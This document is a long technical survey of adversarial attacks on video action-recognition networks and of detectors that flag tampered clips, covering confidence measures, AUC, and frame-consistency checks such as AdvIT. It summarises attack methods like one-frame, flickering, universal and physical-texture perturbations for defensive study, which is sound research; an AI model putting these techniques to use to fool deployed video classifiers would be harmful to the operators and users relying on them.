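# Detecting adversarial examples in video action-recognition models

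## Video classifiers, adversarial videos and detectors

Action recognition is the task of naming what people are doing in a short video, such as riding a bike, shaking hands or peeling apples. Programs that do this help moderate uploads, search video archives, analyse sport and monitor surveillance cameras. Almost all of them use neural networks, which have a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. Someone can make the network name the wrong action by making small, calculated changes to a clip's pixels, while a human viewer notices little or nothing. Researchers call the altered clip an adversarial video.

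One response is a detector, a second program that checks each clip alongside the classifier and flags signs of tampering. It only has to find some trace of the attack, not work out the right action. Published detectors look for that trace in five places: the classifier's confidence, the fit between neighbouring frames, how the prediction shifts when the input changes again, the network's internal features, and disagreement with a second model.

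The target model is the action classifier that the attacker tries to fool and the detector protects. A clean video is one that no attacker has altered. The perturbation is the difference between an adversarial video and the clean video it was made from.

### From frames to class probabilities

The target model receives a clip as a block of numbers. Pony, Naeh and Mannor, in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, write it as X = [x₁, x₂, …, x_T], where each of the T frames has H rows and W columns of pixels and C colour channels, normally red, green and blue. The network turns this block into K raw scores, one per action class. A final operation, softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which users treat as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. A confident prediction might assign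 0.95 to "juggling balls" and spread the rest over hundreds of other actions, while an unsure one might assign 0.3 to the top class.

Networks rarely take in a whole video. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 3D networks described below usually take 16 or 32 frames as input. Software therefore selects frames from the video, then resizes and crops them. If it draws several clips from one video, it also combines the predictions for those clips into a single label. An attacker has to account for frame selection, because perturbing a frame that the software skips has no effect.

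### How the main designs use time

A still-image classifier usually contains a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small grids of learned weights, called kernels, across the picture to detect local patterns such as edges and textures. The main video classifier designs differ in how they extend this approach to handle time.

One early approach runs an ordinary CNN on each frame and passes the results, in order, to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a running summary from each step to the next. This summary lets the model use information from earlier frames, but it also means an error in an early frame can affect every later step. Zhu and colleagues report no clear accuracy gain from LSTMs over the "two-stream" design, in which one CNN processes the frames and another processes optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames.

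Three-dimensional convolution extends the kernel through time, so it covers a small patch of the picture over several consecutive frames and can respond directly to motion. C3D is a plain stack of such layers, in effect a 3D version of a well-known image network. Training it from scratch took weeks. I3D, from 2017, avoided much of that training time by starting with an image network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, stretching ("inflating") each 2D kernel into a 3D one, and continuing training from there. Two later models were designed for efficiency. CSN splits the 3D convolution into two operations, one that mixes information between channels and one that mixes it across space and time, and runs two to three times faster than the best earlier models. X3D starts from a small image network and expands it along several axes, including clip duration, frame rate, resolution,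 width and depth.

SlowFast processes the same clip at two frame rates. Its slow pathway uses few frames and captures what is in the scene. Its fast pathway uses many frames to capture rapid movement, with fewer channels to limit computation. Side connections feed information from one pathway into the other.

Transformers, which were first developed for language processing, replace the sliding kernel with attention. The model cuts the clip into small blocks of space and time and computes how much each block should influence every other. A single layer can therefore link the first frame to the last, whereas a 3D CNN needs many layers. The Multiscale Vision Transformer (MViT) gradually merges blocks, so its early layers work on fine detail and its later layers on fewer, coarser blocks.

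These choices determine which frames an attacker needs. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) perturbed one frame at a time in 32-frame clips and recorded how often the prediction changed at each position. On I3D, the weak points were every fourth frame (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31). The early layers of that model reduce 32 frames to eight sets of features, and the first layer gives the fifth frame in each group of five an average weight of 0.10, against 0.01 to 0.03 for the other four. On SlowFast, the weak frames were 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29, exactly the eight that both pathways process. The CSN variant tested, ir-CSN, treats all frames evenly in its first layers and showed no such pattern, but it was no safer. At the largest perturbation size, attacks on even its most resistant frame position succeeded 75.4% of the time.

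### The datasets

Most of the evidence on detectors comes from four collections of labelled clips. HMDB-51 has 6,849 clips in 51 action classes, mostly from films, and UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 classes. Both are small by current standards. Kinetics-400, from 2017, has 400 classes, with about 240,000 training clips and 20,000 validation clips, each ten seconds long. Its makers publish links instead of video files, so research groups end up testing on different sets of videos, as Zhu and colleagues complain.

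Jester, the fourth dataset, consists of short webcam recordings of hand gestures. It appears less often, though *PAT* (2021), which introduced a detector that looks for adversarial frames, used it with UCF-101. Jester tests whether a model can use movement, which the other datasets mostly do not. In UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, a single frame is often enough to identify the class. For example, a network that recognizes a cricket pitch can guess "cricket bowling" without any information about movement. In Jester, a hand swiping left and a hand swiping right can produce nearly the same frames in the opposite order. A detector that judges whether the scene fits the predicted label should therefore work much better on Kinetics-400 than on Jester.

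### What makes a video adversarial

Write A(X) for the label that the target model gives to clip X, and δ for the perturbation, a block of numbers of the same shape as the clip. The adversarial video is

X̂ = X + δ, with A(X̂) ≠ A(X) and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change anywhere in δ, so the second condition means that no colour value of any pixel in any frame can change by more than ε. Digital video normally stores each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 allows a change of about 3% of the range. Hwang and colleagues used limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and 8 is a common choice elsewhere. The altered values must also stay within the valid range.

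This definition describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label k, so that A(X̂) = k. Experimenters normally start with clips that the target model classifies correctly and report the share that the attack causes it to misclassify, called the attack success rate or fooling rate.

The limit ε caps the size of each change but not the number of changes or how they vary over time. Some attacks minimise the number of frames they change. Pony and colleagues define two measures: "thickness", the average size of the perturbation, and "roughness", the average difference between one frame's perturbation and the next. A single measure of how small a perturbation is can mislead about how visible it is. In one of their examples, the thicker perturbation (7.45% of the pixel range against 2.97%) was harder to notice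 because it changed more smoothly.

In *ReToMe-VA*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish restricted attacks, which obey a bound like the one above, from unrestricted attacks, which can change pixels a great deal as long as the result looks natural, for example with a different colour scheme or texture. Their unrestricted attack uses an image-generating diffusion model to re-render the frames. They argue that bounded perturbations are often easier to spot because they leave visible noise.

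### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its design and learned weights. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or only a substitute model. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) noted in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* that black-box attacks on video were still unexplored; there are now many. Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, divide black-box attacks into query-based attacks, which submit clips to the target model and use its outputs to guide the attack, and transfer-based attacks, which design the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it also working on the target.

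An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from its knowledge of the target model, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. A static attack ignores any detector, while an adaptive attack tries both to fool the target model and to evade the detector. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, describe the white-box setting as the most challenging case for a detector. In their experiments, however, the attacker has full access to the classifier but does not try to evade the detector, so the attacks are white-box and static. A high detection score under those conditions is evidence about attackers who do not know, or do not care, that a detector is running.

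*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, October 2026) makes the same distinction for defences that clean up the input. Its non-adaptive attacks target the undefended classifier, with the defence added only for the final test, while its adaptive attacks run with the defence in place throughout. *VCR-Bench* warns that non-adaptive tests can overstate how much a defence helps.

### What the perturbations look like

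The most direct attacks alter every frame. Mumcu and Yilmaz adapted two image attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), to whole clips and named the video versions FGSM-v and PGD-v. Both add fine, grainy noise to every pixel of every frame. FGSM-v sets the noise in one step, while PGD-v refines it over many. The noise is practically invisible at a low limit but almost obvious at the strongest setting Mumcu and Yilmaz tried, which was ten times the default.

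Sparse attacks add noise to only a few frames. An early white-box version from 2019 targeted models that combine a CNN with an LSTM, whose memory carries the effect of the noise forward to clean frames. Hwang and colleagues tested it on newer models, where it had fooling rates of 81% on I3D, 72% on SlowFast and 68% on ir-CSN, lower than those of their own attack. Attacks can also be sparse within each frame. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) tests its detector on "adversarial framing", which puts a four-pixel-wide border around each frame and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

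The One Frame Attack, from Hwang and colleagues, changes only one frame, at one of the weak positions described above. That frame stays on screen for 33 or 40 milliseconds, depending on the frame rate. With pixel changes limited to 2 out of 255, the attack changed the prediction for 83% of clips on I3D, 73% on SlowFast and 60% on ir-CSN. With a limit of 16, all three figures were 97% or higher. A viewer who paused on the altered frame might see faint noise, but would almost certainly not notice it during playback.

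The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues shifts the colour of an entire frame by one uniform amount and changes that amount from frame to frame, so the perturbation consists of only three numbers per frame. The lighting in the clip appears to waver. Perturbations made for one video averaged 1% of the pixel range and fooled I3D every time. An attacker can also produce the effect physically, with a coloured LED bulb in the room. Hwang and colleagues doubt that the attack is discreet, arguing that people notice changes over time more readily than changes across a picture. Pony and colleagues reply, in effect, that real footage is full of lighting changes. Both can be right, because the size of the flicker varies so much. A single flicker pattern meant to work on any video needed an average shift of about 15% of the pixel range to fool I3D 93% of the time.

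That last variant is one type of universal perturbation, a pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any video. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) showed that the pattern need not vary over time. The same barely perceptible 2D texture on every frame fooled C3D on 87.6% of UCF-101 clips from the class under attack, practically the same rate as a pattern that changed with each frame. The U3D attack of Xie, Wang and colleagues uses a three-dimensional pattern, with two dimensions of space and one of time. Its colours change smoothly from pixel to pixel, without the sharp grain of PGD noise. Kim and colleagues instead designed a universal pattern that makes neighbouring frames look unrelated to an image network, although their features are very similar in ordinary video. A detector that compares neighbouring frames would presumably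 detect this pattern more easily than U3D.

Shasha Li and colleagues introduced Geo-Trap, a black-box attack, in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (2021). It searches for noise patterns that shift, stretch or rotate from one frame to the next, which leaves far fewer possibilities to try than treating each frame's noise as independent. Query-based attacks such as Geo-Trap leave traces in both the adversarial video and the stream of test clips sent to the target model. Mumcu and Yilmaz name detecting attacks while these clips are being sent as future work.

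StyleFool (2023) is an unrestricted attack, so it may change pixel values a great deal. It uses style transfer, the method that makes a photograph look like a painting, to change a clip's colours and textures. A viewer who compared the two versions would see the difference at once, but without the original, the adversarial clip can pass for footage with a colour filter. Like U3D, StyleFool also stays consistent over time, and Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, single out these two attacks as hard cases for a detector that relies on consistency between frames.

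Attacks also differ in how they affect the target model's confidence. Mumcu and Yilmaz recorded the probability that each of four models, CSN, SlowFast, MViT and X3D, assigned to the wrong class after a successful attack. The averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 under PGD-v, 0.23 to 0.66 under FGSM-v, 0.12 to 0.73 under the One Frame Attack, and 0.06 to 0.39 under flickering. PGD-v therefore produces wrong answers with near certainty, while under flickering the wrong class scores barely higher than the others. A detector that looks only for very high confidence, or only for low confidence, can easily miss attacks that have the opposite effect.

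### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Most detector papers test on some of the attacks listed above, but newer ones have since appeared, and several make the attacker's work easier. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attack that sends no queries, so there is no query traffic to monitor. The attack lays the same faint, outline-like imprint, taken from another video, over every frame of the clip. On 100 videos from each of UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, it fooled C3D and I3D between 70% and 74% of the time, about as often as an older attack that needed some 3,000 to 5,000 queries per video.

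Attackers can also exploit pretrained video models. Many current classifiers are built by taking a general-purpose network trained on a huge video collection and adapting it to a specific task. The general-purpose network is often free to download. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, showed that an attacker with only this public network can design perturbations that carry over to the models built on it, without knowing their task, training data or final design, and without querying them. Their method keeps the perturbation within the usual pixel limit and also optimizes it to break the continuity between frames. They demonstrated the attack on 24 video tasks.

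Mixture-of-experts models can also be attacked through their router, a small network that chooses which of several sub-networks, the experts, will process a given clip. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked the router and experts together, so that the router sends the clip to an ill-suited expert and the perturbation also misleads that expert. Their test model had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples in order to resist them, and it classified about half of clean UCF-101 clips correctly. Its accuracy fell to 22% under ordinary PGD with ε = 8/255 and to 5% under the joint attack. Both attacks obey the same pixel limit, so the extra damage comes from which parts of the network the joint attack targets.

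In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (October 2026) describe a physical attack that needs no access to the video file. They printed a conspicuous texture, fixed it to an object in the scene and let the camera move freely. In a simulated version of the test, on held-out clips of people handling objects, the texture turned 35% of correct predictions into errors on V-JEPA2, 26% on InternVideo2 and 18% on VideoMAE, all pretrained models. These rates are well below those of digital attacks, and part of the effect comes from blocking the view, since a black patch caused 11% errors on VideoMAE. But the texture moves with its object and doesn't disrupt the continuity between frames, which may make several of the traces that detectors look for less useful.

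Better classifiers are still vulnerable to the older attacks. The benchmark of Plinskiy and colleagues covers 30 classifiers, and the published summary gives results for 19 of them on 100 Kinetics-400 videos. Averaged over all attacks, success rates ranged from 49.5% on TAdaFormer to 76.9% on the older R(2+1)D. UniFormerV2 had the best accuracy on clean videos, 86.7%, but the attacks still changed an average of 68.9% of its correct answers to wrong ones. These averages understate the problem because they include some weak attacks. I-FGSM, an iterated form of FGSM close to PGD, succeeded 93% of the time across the undefended models. Results from a hundred videos and one perturbation limit are weak evidence for ranking the models, but they are enough to conclude that all of them are vulnerable.

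### Detection and correction

Besides retraining the target model, a defender can respond to adversarial videos with correction or detection. In correction, the defender tries to remove or weaken the perturbation so that the target model labels the clip correctly. In detection, the defender leaves the clip unchanged and decides only whether to trust the label. The operator then decides separately whether to reject a flagged clip, send it to a human reviewer or ask for another recording.

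SECVID, the system of Song and colleagues, is a correction method. It converts each clip into a compressed form in which most values are near zero, rounds the remaining values to a small allowed set, and rebuilds a video for the classifier. The rounding disrupts finely tuned perturbations. Because SECVID processes every video, it slightly lowers accuracy on clean ones and makes classification between 1.7 and 4.4 times slower. It also needs its own training. Simpler corrections need less computation but are much less effective. In the *VCR-Bench* tests, the best of six, rotating the frames, raised accuracy under the I-FGSM attack from 5.2% to 14.0%, while smoothing the frames over time slightly lowered it.

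A detector does not change the classifier's predictions on clean videos, and it can be fast. *PAT* reports an average of 0.01 seconds per video on a single graphics card. A detector's errors are false alarms and missed attacks. Detection is also a more modest goal than correction, because a detector may flag a clip without being able to recover the true action. Song and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer correction. However, a correction method can also serve as a detector, since a drastic change in the model's prediction after correction suggests an attack. Mumcu and Yilmaz made a detector from Shuffle, a correction method that reorders the frames, by measuring how far the prediction moved.

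### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Nearly every detector gives a video a single detection score, with higher scores meaning the video is more suspicious. The operator picks a threshold h, and the system flags any video whose score exceeds it. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial videos that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean videos that it flags. Lowering h raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. The conclusion of *PAT*, for example, reports a "good detection rate" without a number. *USAD* (2026) reports both rates for its statistical test, which caught 81.5% of sparse attacks on UCF-101 clips with a false positive rate of 0.0%.

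The threshold h can be set without adversarial examples. Mumcu and Yilmaz compute scores for a set of clean videos and place h at a chosen percentile of those scores. At the 95th percentile, the detector will flag about 5% of new clean videos if they resemble the videos used to set the threshold.

To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible h. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

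Suppose three clean videos score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three adversarial videos score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an adversarial video with a clean one. The adversarial video with 0.4 beats two of the clean scores and loses to 0.6. The videos with 0.7 and 0.9 beat all three. That makes 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 wins out of 9, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Moving the threshold down through the same scores traces the ROC curve:

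| Threshold h | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The curve has height 2/3 between false positive rates of 0 and 1/3, which contributes an area of 2/9. It has height 1 from 1/3 to 1, which contributes 6/9. The total area is again 8/9.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give adversarial videos lower scores than clean ones, so as it stands it is worse than a coin toss. For example, when Mumcu and Yilmaz tested Shuffle against PGD-v on SlowFast, its AUC was 0.211 at the attack's default strength and fell to 0.06 at higher strengths. The toy example also suggests a limit of AUC. An AUC of 0.89 sounds good, but an operator who wanted to catch all three adversarial videos would have to accept a false alarm on one clean video in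 three.

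## Detectors that read the classifier's confidence

The simplest detectors use only the probabilities that the target model already produces, so they need no second network, no training and no examples of attacks. The model divides the space of possible clips into regions, one per label. An attacker who wants a small perturbation pushes the clip just over the nearest border, called the decision boundary. On the boundary, two classes tie for first place, so neither can have a probability above 0.5, and just beyond it the wrong class leads by very little. If the model is confident about most clean videos, low confidence is therefore a warning sign of an attack.

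The idea comes from work on images. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out that an attack that stops when the wrong class reaches about 50% confidence is often easy to spot, because classifiers tend to be more confident than that on clean images. Some attacks do stop that early, such as DeepFool, which adds just enough perturbation to change an image's label (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017, *SafetyNet*). The more recent *USAD* also assumes that adversarial examples often lie near decision boundaries and carry more uncertainty, although its test compares internal features across batches of inputs.

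### Four measures of doubt

Let p₁, …, p_K be the target model's probabilities for its K classes. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them, and a detector can use

1 − max p_k

as its detection score. This measure goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, who used it to find ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs.

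Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k.

The entropy of the model's output, H(p), is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the 400 classes of Kinetics-400, that maximum is about 5.99 with natural logarithms. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the KL divergence between the model's output and a uniform distribution, which equals log K − H(p), and found that its results closely tracked those of the maximum probability.

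The top-two margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest probabilities. Lu and colleagues instead divided the second-highest by the highest, so a ratio near 1 means the two are nearly equal. If a classifier gives an image 60% for "dog" and 15% for "cat", the ratio is 0.25.

Maximum probability, margin and entropy can rank clips differently. Suppose one clip has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another has 0.50 for one class and 0.01 for each of fifty others. The maximum probability is the same for both. The first clip looks far more suspicious by margin (0.05 against 0.49), but the second looks more suspicious by entropy (2.65 against 0.86 nats).

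The fourth measure comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. If the operator leaves dropout on after training, the same input gives a slightly different answer on each pass. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image T = 50 times and measured how much the answers varied:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ p⁽ᵗ⁾·p⁽ᵗ⁾ − p̄·p̄,

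where p⁽ᵗ⁾ is the list of probabilities from pass t, p̄ is the average over all passes, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. U is zero when every pass agrees.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argue for a related quantity, mutual information:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(p⁽ᵗ⁾).

With two classes, if every pass gives 50/50, both terms are 0.69 and I is zero. If half the passes put all the probability on one class and half put it all on the other, the first term is 0.69 but the second is zero, so I is 0.69. The first pattern fits an ambiguous image, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The second suggests an input unlike anything in the training data, which is where Smith and Gal expect adversarial images to lie. Plain entropy gives both patterns the same score. Smith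 and Gal also show that the variance across passes is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of I, which would explain why variance does fairly well.

Dropout detectors need a lot of computation because they can take fifty passes through a 3D network. They need much less if only the last layers use dropout, as in Smith and Gal's experiment, because the software can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last ones.

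### When the attack stops

All four measures depend on the attacker stopping early. Feinman and colleagues tested this by running two versions of the basic iterative method, another name for I-FGSM, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One version stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. Dropout uncertainty rose above that of the original image for 83.4% of the images from the first version but only 4.0% of those from the second, where the classifier nearly always appeared more certain than it had been on the clean images.

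Another image attack, by Carlini and Wagner, has a setting, κ, that controls how confident the classifier is in the wrong class. The attack tries to make the raw score of the wrong class exceed every other score by κ. Softmax turns differences between raw scores into ratios of probabilities, so the wrong class ends up e^κ times as probable as the runner-up. The two are equally probable at κ = 0, but at κ = 5 the wrong class is about 148 times as probable, and neither a margin nor an entropy detector would flag the input. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the AUC of both maximum-probability and dropout detectors fell drastically as κ rose, eventually to around 0.5 or below.

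Smith and Gal found the same reversal on photographs of cats and dogs. Against two iterative attacks, the entropy of the ordinary network had an AUC between 0.30 and 0.35, and the entropy of the averaged dropout passes, H(p̄), had an AUC between 0.05 and 0.07. Mutual information was the only useful measure, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.73 against the iterative attacks but only 0.53 to 0.56 against the one-step attack. Mutual information can never exceed H(p̄), so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough also drives mutual information towards zero.

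One argument for these detectors is that they force the attacker to change the input more. When Hendrycks and Gimpel required their CIFAR-10 attack to produce outputs about as far from uniform as those of clean images, the average L2 norm of the perturbation roughly tripled, from 0.43 to 1.38, and the attack failed on 17% of images. They still conceded that attackers could already get past the softmax check. Whether the added difficulty matters depends on how much room the pixel limit leaves for larger perturbations, and on video it seems to leave plenty.

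### Confidence after attacks on video

Mumcu and Yilmaz measured the wrong-class probabilities, given earlier as ranges, on about 1,550 attacked Kinetics-400 clips per target model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each attack and model.

| Target model | PGD-v | FGSM-v | One Frame Attack | Flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSN | 0.94 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.24 | 0.42 ± 0.22 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |
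| SlowFast | 0.92 ± 0.17 | 0.23 ± 0.24 | 0.12 ± 0.14 | 0.12 ± 0.14 |
| MViT | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 0.58 ± 0.28 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.39 ± 0.20 |
| X3D | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 0.66 ± 0.28 | 0.67 ± 0.26 | 0.37 ± 0.22 |

The near-boundary explanation fits flickering quite well but doesn't fit PGD-v at all. PGD-v reached these values at its default strength, which limits each pixel's change to about 3% of the pixel range. It isn't explicitly set to produce high confidence, but it keeps increasing the model's error until its last step.

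A detector on X3D that flags any clip whose top probability is below 0.5 would catch the average flickering clip, at 0.37, but miss the average clip from each of the other three attacks. Individual clips vary around these averages, and if their values roughly followed a bell curve, the detector would catch about 72% of flickering clips, 28% of FGSM-v clips and 26% of One Frame clips. These are only rough guesses, because probabilities can't go above 1 and a bell curve has no upper limit. For PGD-v, the mean of 0.96 and standard deviation of 0.10 guarantee that the detector would catch no more than about 5% of clips, whatever the shape of the distribution.

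On CSN, the same alarm would flag the average clip from every attack except PGD-v, but on MViT it would flag only the average flickering clip. The approach looks most promising against flickering on CSN, where the top probability is 0.06. That is very low for a model that reached 0.94 under PGD-v, and few correctly labelled clean clips should score that low.

The table has no confidences for clean videos, so neither an AUC nor a false positive rate can be calculated from it. If X3D gave nearly all clean clips more than 0.9, an alarm for confidences below 0.5 would catch most flickering with few false alarms, but if it gave many of them 0.4, the alarm would flag too many clean clips to be useful. SlowFast's entries for the One Frame Attack and flickering also have identical means and standard deviations. This may be a copying error, since the two attacks have little in common, so it would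 be unwise to rely on either entry.

*Uncertainty-sensitive Activity Recognition* (Roitberg, Haurilet and colleagues, 2021) compared confidence with accuracy on clean clips for I3D and a similar 3D network, P3D. On Drive&Act, a set of clips of people in cars, P3D gave most clips more than 90% confidence although its accuracy was much lower. On HMDB-51, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 20 percentage points. Overconfidence reduces false alarms because fewer clean clips fall below the alarm level, but it also means that the model can give wrong answers with high confidence without any attack. The standard remedy is to divide all raw scores by a constant before softmax. In one test, this cut I3D's gap from 16.0% to 8.6% without changing any labels. It also lowers the probabilities, so an operator who applied it would have to reset the alarm level.

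Averaging scores across clips can also lower the confidence that a detector reads. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018) follows the common practice of averaging softmax scores over 30 views of each video, with three crops at each of ten points in time. If half the views gave 0.95 to one action and the other half gave 0.95 to another, neither action could average more than 0.5, even though every view had a high-confidence prediction. A clean video that shows two actions in turn could produce this result as easily as an attack that affects only some of the views.

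A detector could counter PGD-v by also flagging suspiciously high confidence. Softmax makes this difficult because it compresses high scores into a narrow range just below 1. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) therefore sets its thresholds on the raw scores, where an over-optimized image can still stand out. That work is on images, so the method would need to be tested separately on video.

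### Clean videos that the model gets wrong

Mumcu and Yilmaz used only videos that the target model classified correctly before the attack. This is sensible for measuring attacks, since an attacker has no reason to alter a clip the model already misclassifies. But it makes a test too easy for confidence detectors, because it removes the clean clips most likely to cause false alarms.

Hendrycks and Gimpel originally used the maximum probability to find clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It separated correct from incorrect clean predictions with an AUC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A detector that flags low confidence is largely an error detector, so it will also flag misclassified clean inputs.

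Suppose an alarm flags 5% of correctly classified clean videos and 50% of misclassified ones, and the model is right 80% of the time. Testing only on correctly classified videos would give a false positive rate of 5%, but the rate in use, over all clean videos, would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. An operator who only wants to know which labels to distrust may not mind, since many of the false positives are videos the model mislabeled, but someone investigating attacks would waste a lot of time on them.

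### A direct test on video

This approach has very rarely been tested directly on video. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, from Intel Labs, includes one such test as a baseline. The researchers trained a 3D network on UCF-101, attacked it with the four-pixel border described earlier, and used softmax confidence to tell clean clips from attacked ones. Against the white-box attack, which cut accuracy from 84.1% to 4.2%, the AUC was 0.12, meaning that the network was more confident about the attacked clip in 88% of clean-attacked pairs. Misclassified clean clips can't explain this result. Even if the clean set included all of them and each looked more suspicious than every attacked clip, the AUC using only correctly classified clean clips would be at most about 0.14.

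Against the black-box version, the AUC was 0.727, but that attack left the model with 63.1% accuracy, so most of the framed clips still got the right label. Part of the AUC probably reflects the border making the model less confident without fooling it. Reversing the rule, so that the detector flags high-confidence clips, would turn 0.12 into 0.88 and 0.727 into 0.273, so the defender would have to know which kind of attack to expect. Results from one attack on one network are weak evidence, but they agree with the image results and with the PGD-v column of the table.

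Even less evidence supports using dropout-style uncertainty to detect adversarial videos. *Uncertainty aware audiovisual activity recognition using deep Bayesian variational inference* (2018) applied it to three-second clips, but to recognize unfamiliar kinds of activity rather than attacks. Most papers on purpose-built video detectors don't compare them with confidence-based ones. *PAT* compares its detector with two other video detectors, and Mumcu and Yilmaz do the same with theirs, so neither paper shows how much its detector improves on reading the target model's confidence.

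## Detectors that check each frame against its neighbours

At 25 frames per second, neighbouring frames are 40 milliseconds apart. A waving hand moves only a little in that time and the wall behind it usually doesn't move at all, so most of a frame is predictable from the one before. Adversarial noise doesn't have to be predictable in this way. PGD-v, for example, adjusts every pixel of every frame to increase the target model's error, and nothing in that procedure keeps the noise similar between neighbouring frames. A detector can therefore look for changes over time that real movement would not produce. In principle this should work however confident the target model is in the wrong label, unlike the confidence checks.

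*Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) gives some support for the premise that attacks disrupt the continuity between frames. It found that perturbations distort the optical flow estimated from an attacked clip, so moving one frame's pixels along that flow no longer reproduces the next frame well. The method then searches for a second perturbation that reduces this mismatch and adds it to the clip. On UCF-101 and HMDB-51, this improved robustness to four attacks by up to 72 points. A gain that large would be unlikely if the attacks had left the continuity between frames intact.

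### AdvIT: predicting a frame from earlier ones

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, turned the idea into a detector. To check frame X_t, AdvIT takes an earlier frame X_{t−i} and goes through these steps:

1. An optical-flow network, FlowNet 2.0, estimates how far each pixel moved between the two frames, horizontally and vertically.
2. AdvIT adds random noise α, drawn from a normal distribution, to these estimated movements.
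3. It moves ("warps") the pixels of the earlier frame accordingly. The result is a pseudo frame, a guess at X_t made entirely from the earlier frame's pixels.
4. The target model processes the real frame and the pseudo frame.
5. AdvIT compares the two outputs. A large difference counts as a sign of attack.

The pseudo frame is warp(R(X_{t−i}, X_t) + α, X_{t−i}), where R is the flow network and α is the noise. The noise makes the exact pseudo frame harder for an attacker to predict, and Xiao and colleagues report that detection is almost unchanged when the attacker knows about AdvIT.

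The method depends on the attack affecting the pseudo frame much less than the real one, as Lo (2021) describes in *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video*. If the earlier frame is clean, the attacker can influence the pseudo frame only by distorting the flow. If the earlier frame is also perturbed, warping carries the perturbation along but shifts it away from the pixel positions it was designed for. AdvIT needs no attack examples and no training beyond that of the flow network, and it takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

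For action recognition, Xiao and colleagues used a model that passes each frame through Inception V2, an image network, and then passes the results to an LSTM. The LSTM produces raw scores for all C classes at each of the N frames, and the model averages them over the frames to choose a label. AdvIT replaces the whole clip with pseudo frames and runs the model again. It then strings the N × C raw scores from each run into one long list and applies softmax to each list. This gives two probability distributions, P for the real clip and P̂ for the pseudo clip. The detection score is

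s = ½ [KL(P‖P̂) + KL(P̂‖P)], where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_j log(P_j / Q_j).

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so AdvIT averages the two directions. For example, with a single frame and two classes, the model might output (0.90, 0.10) for the real frame. The score is then about 0.01 if the model outputs (0.85, 0.15) for the pseudo frame, and about 1.25 if it outputs (0.20, 0.80).

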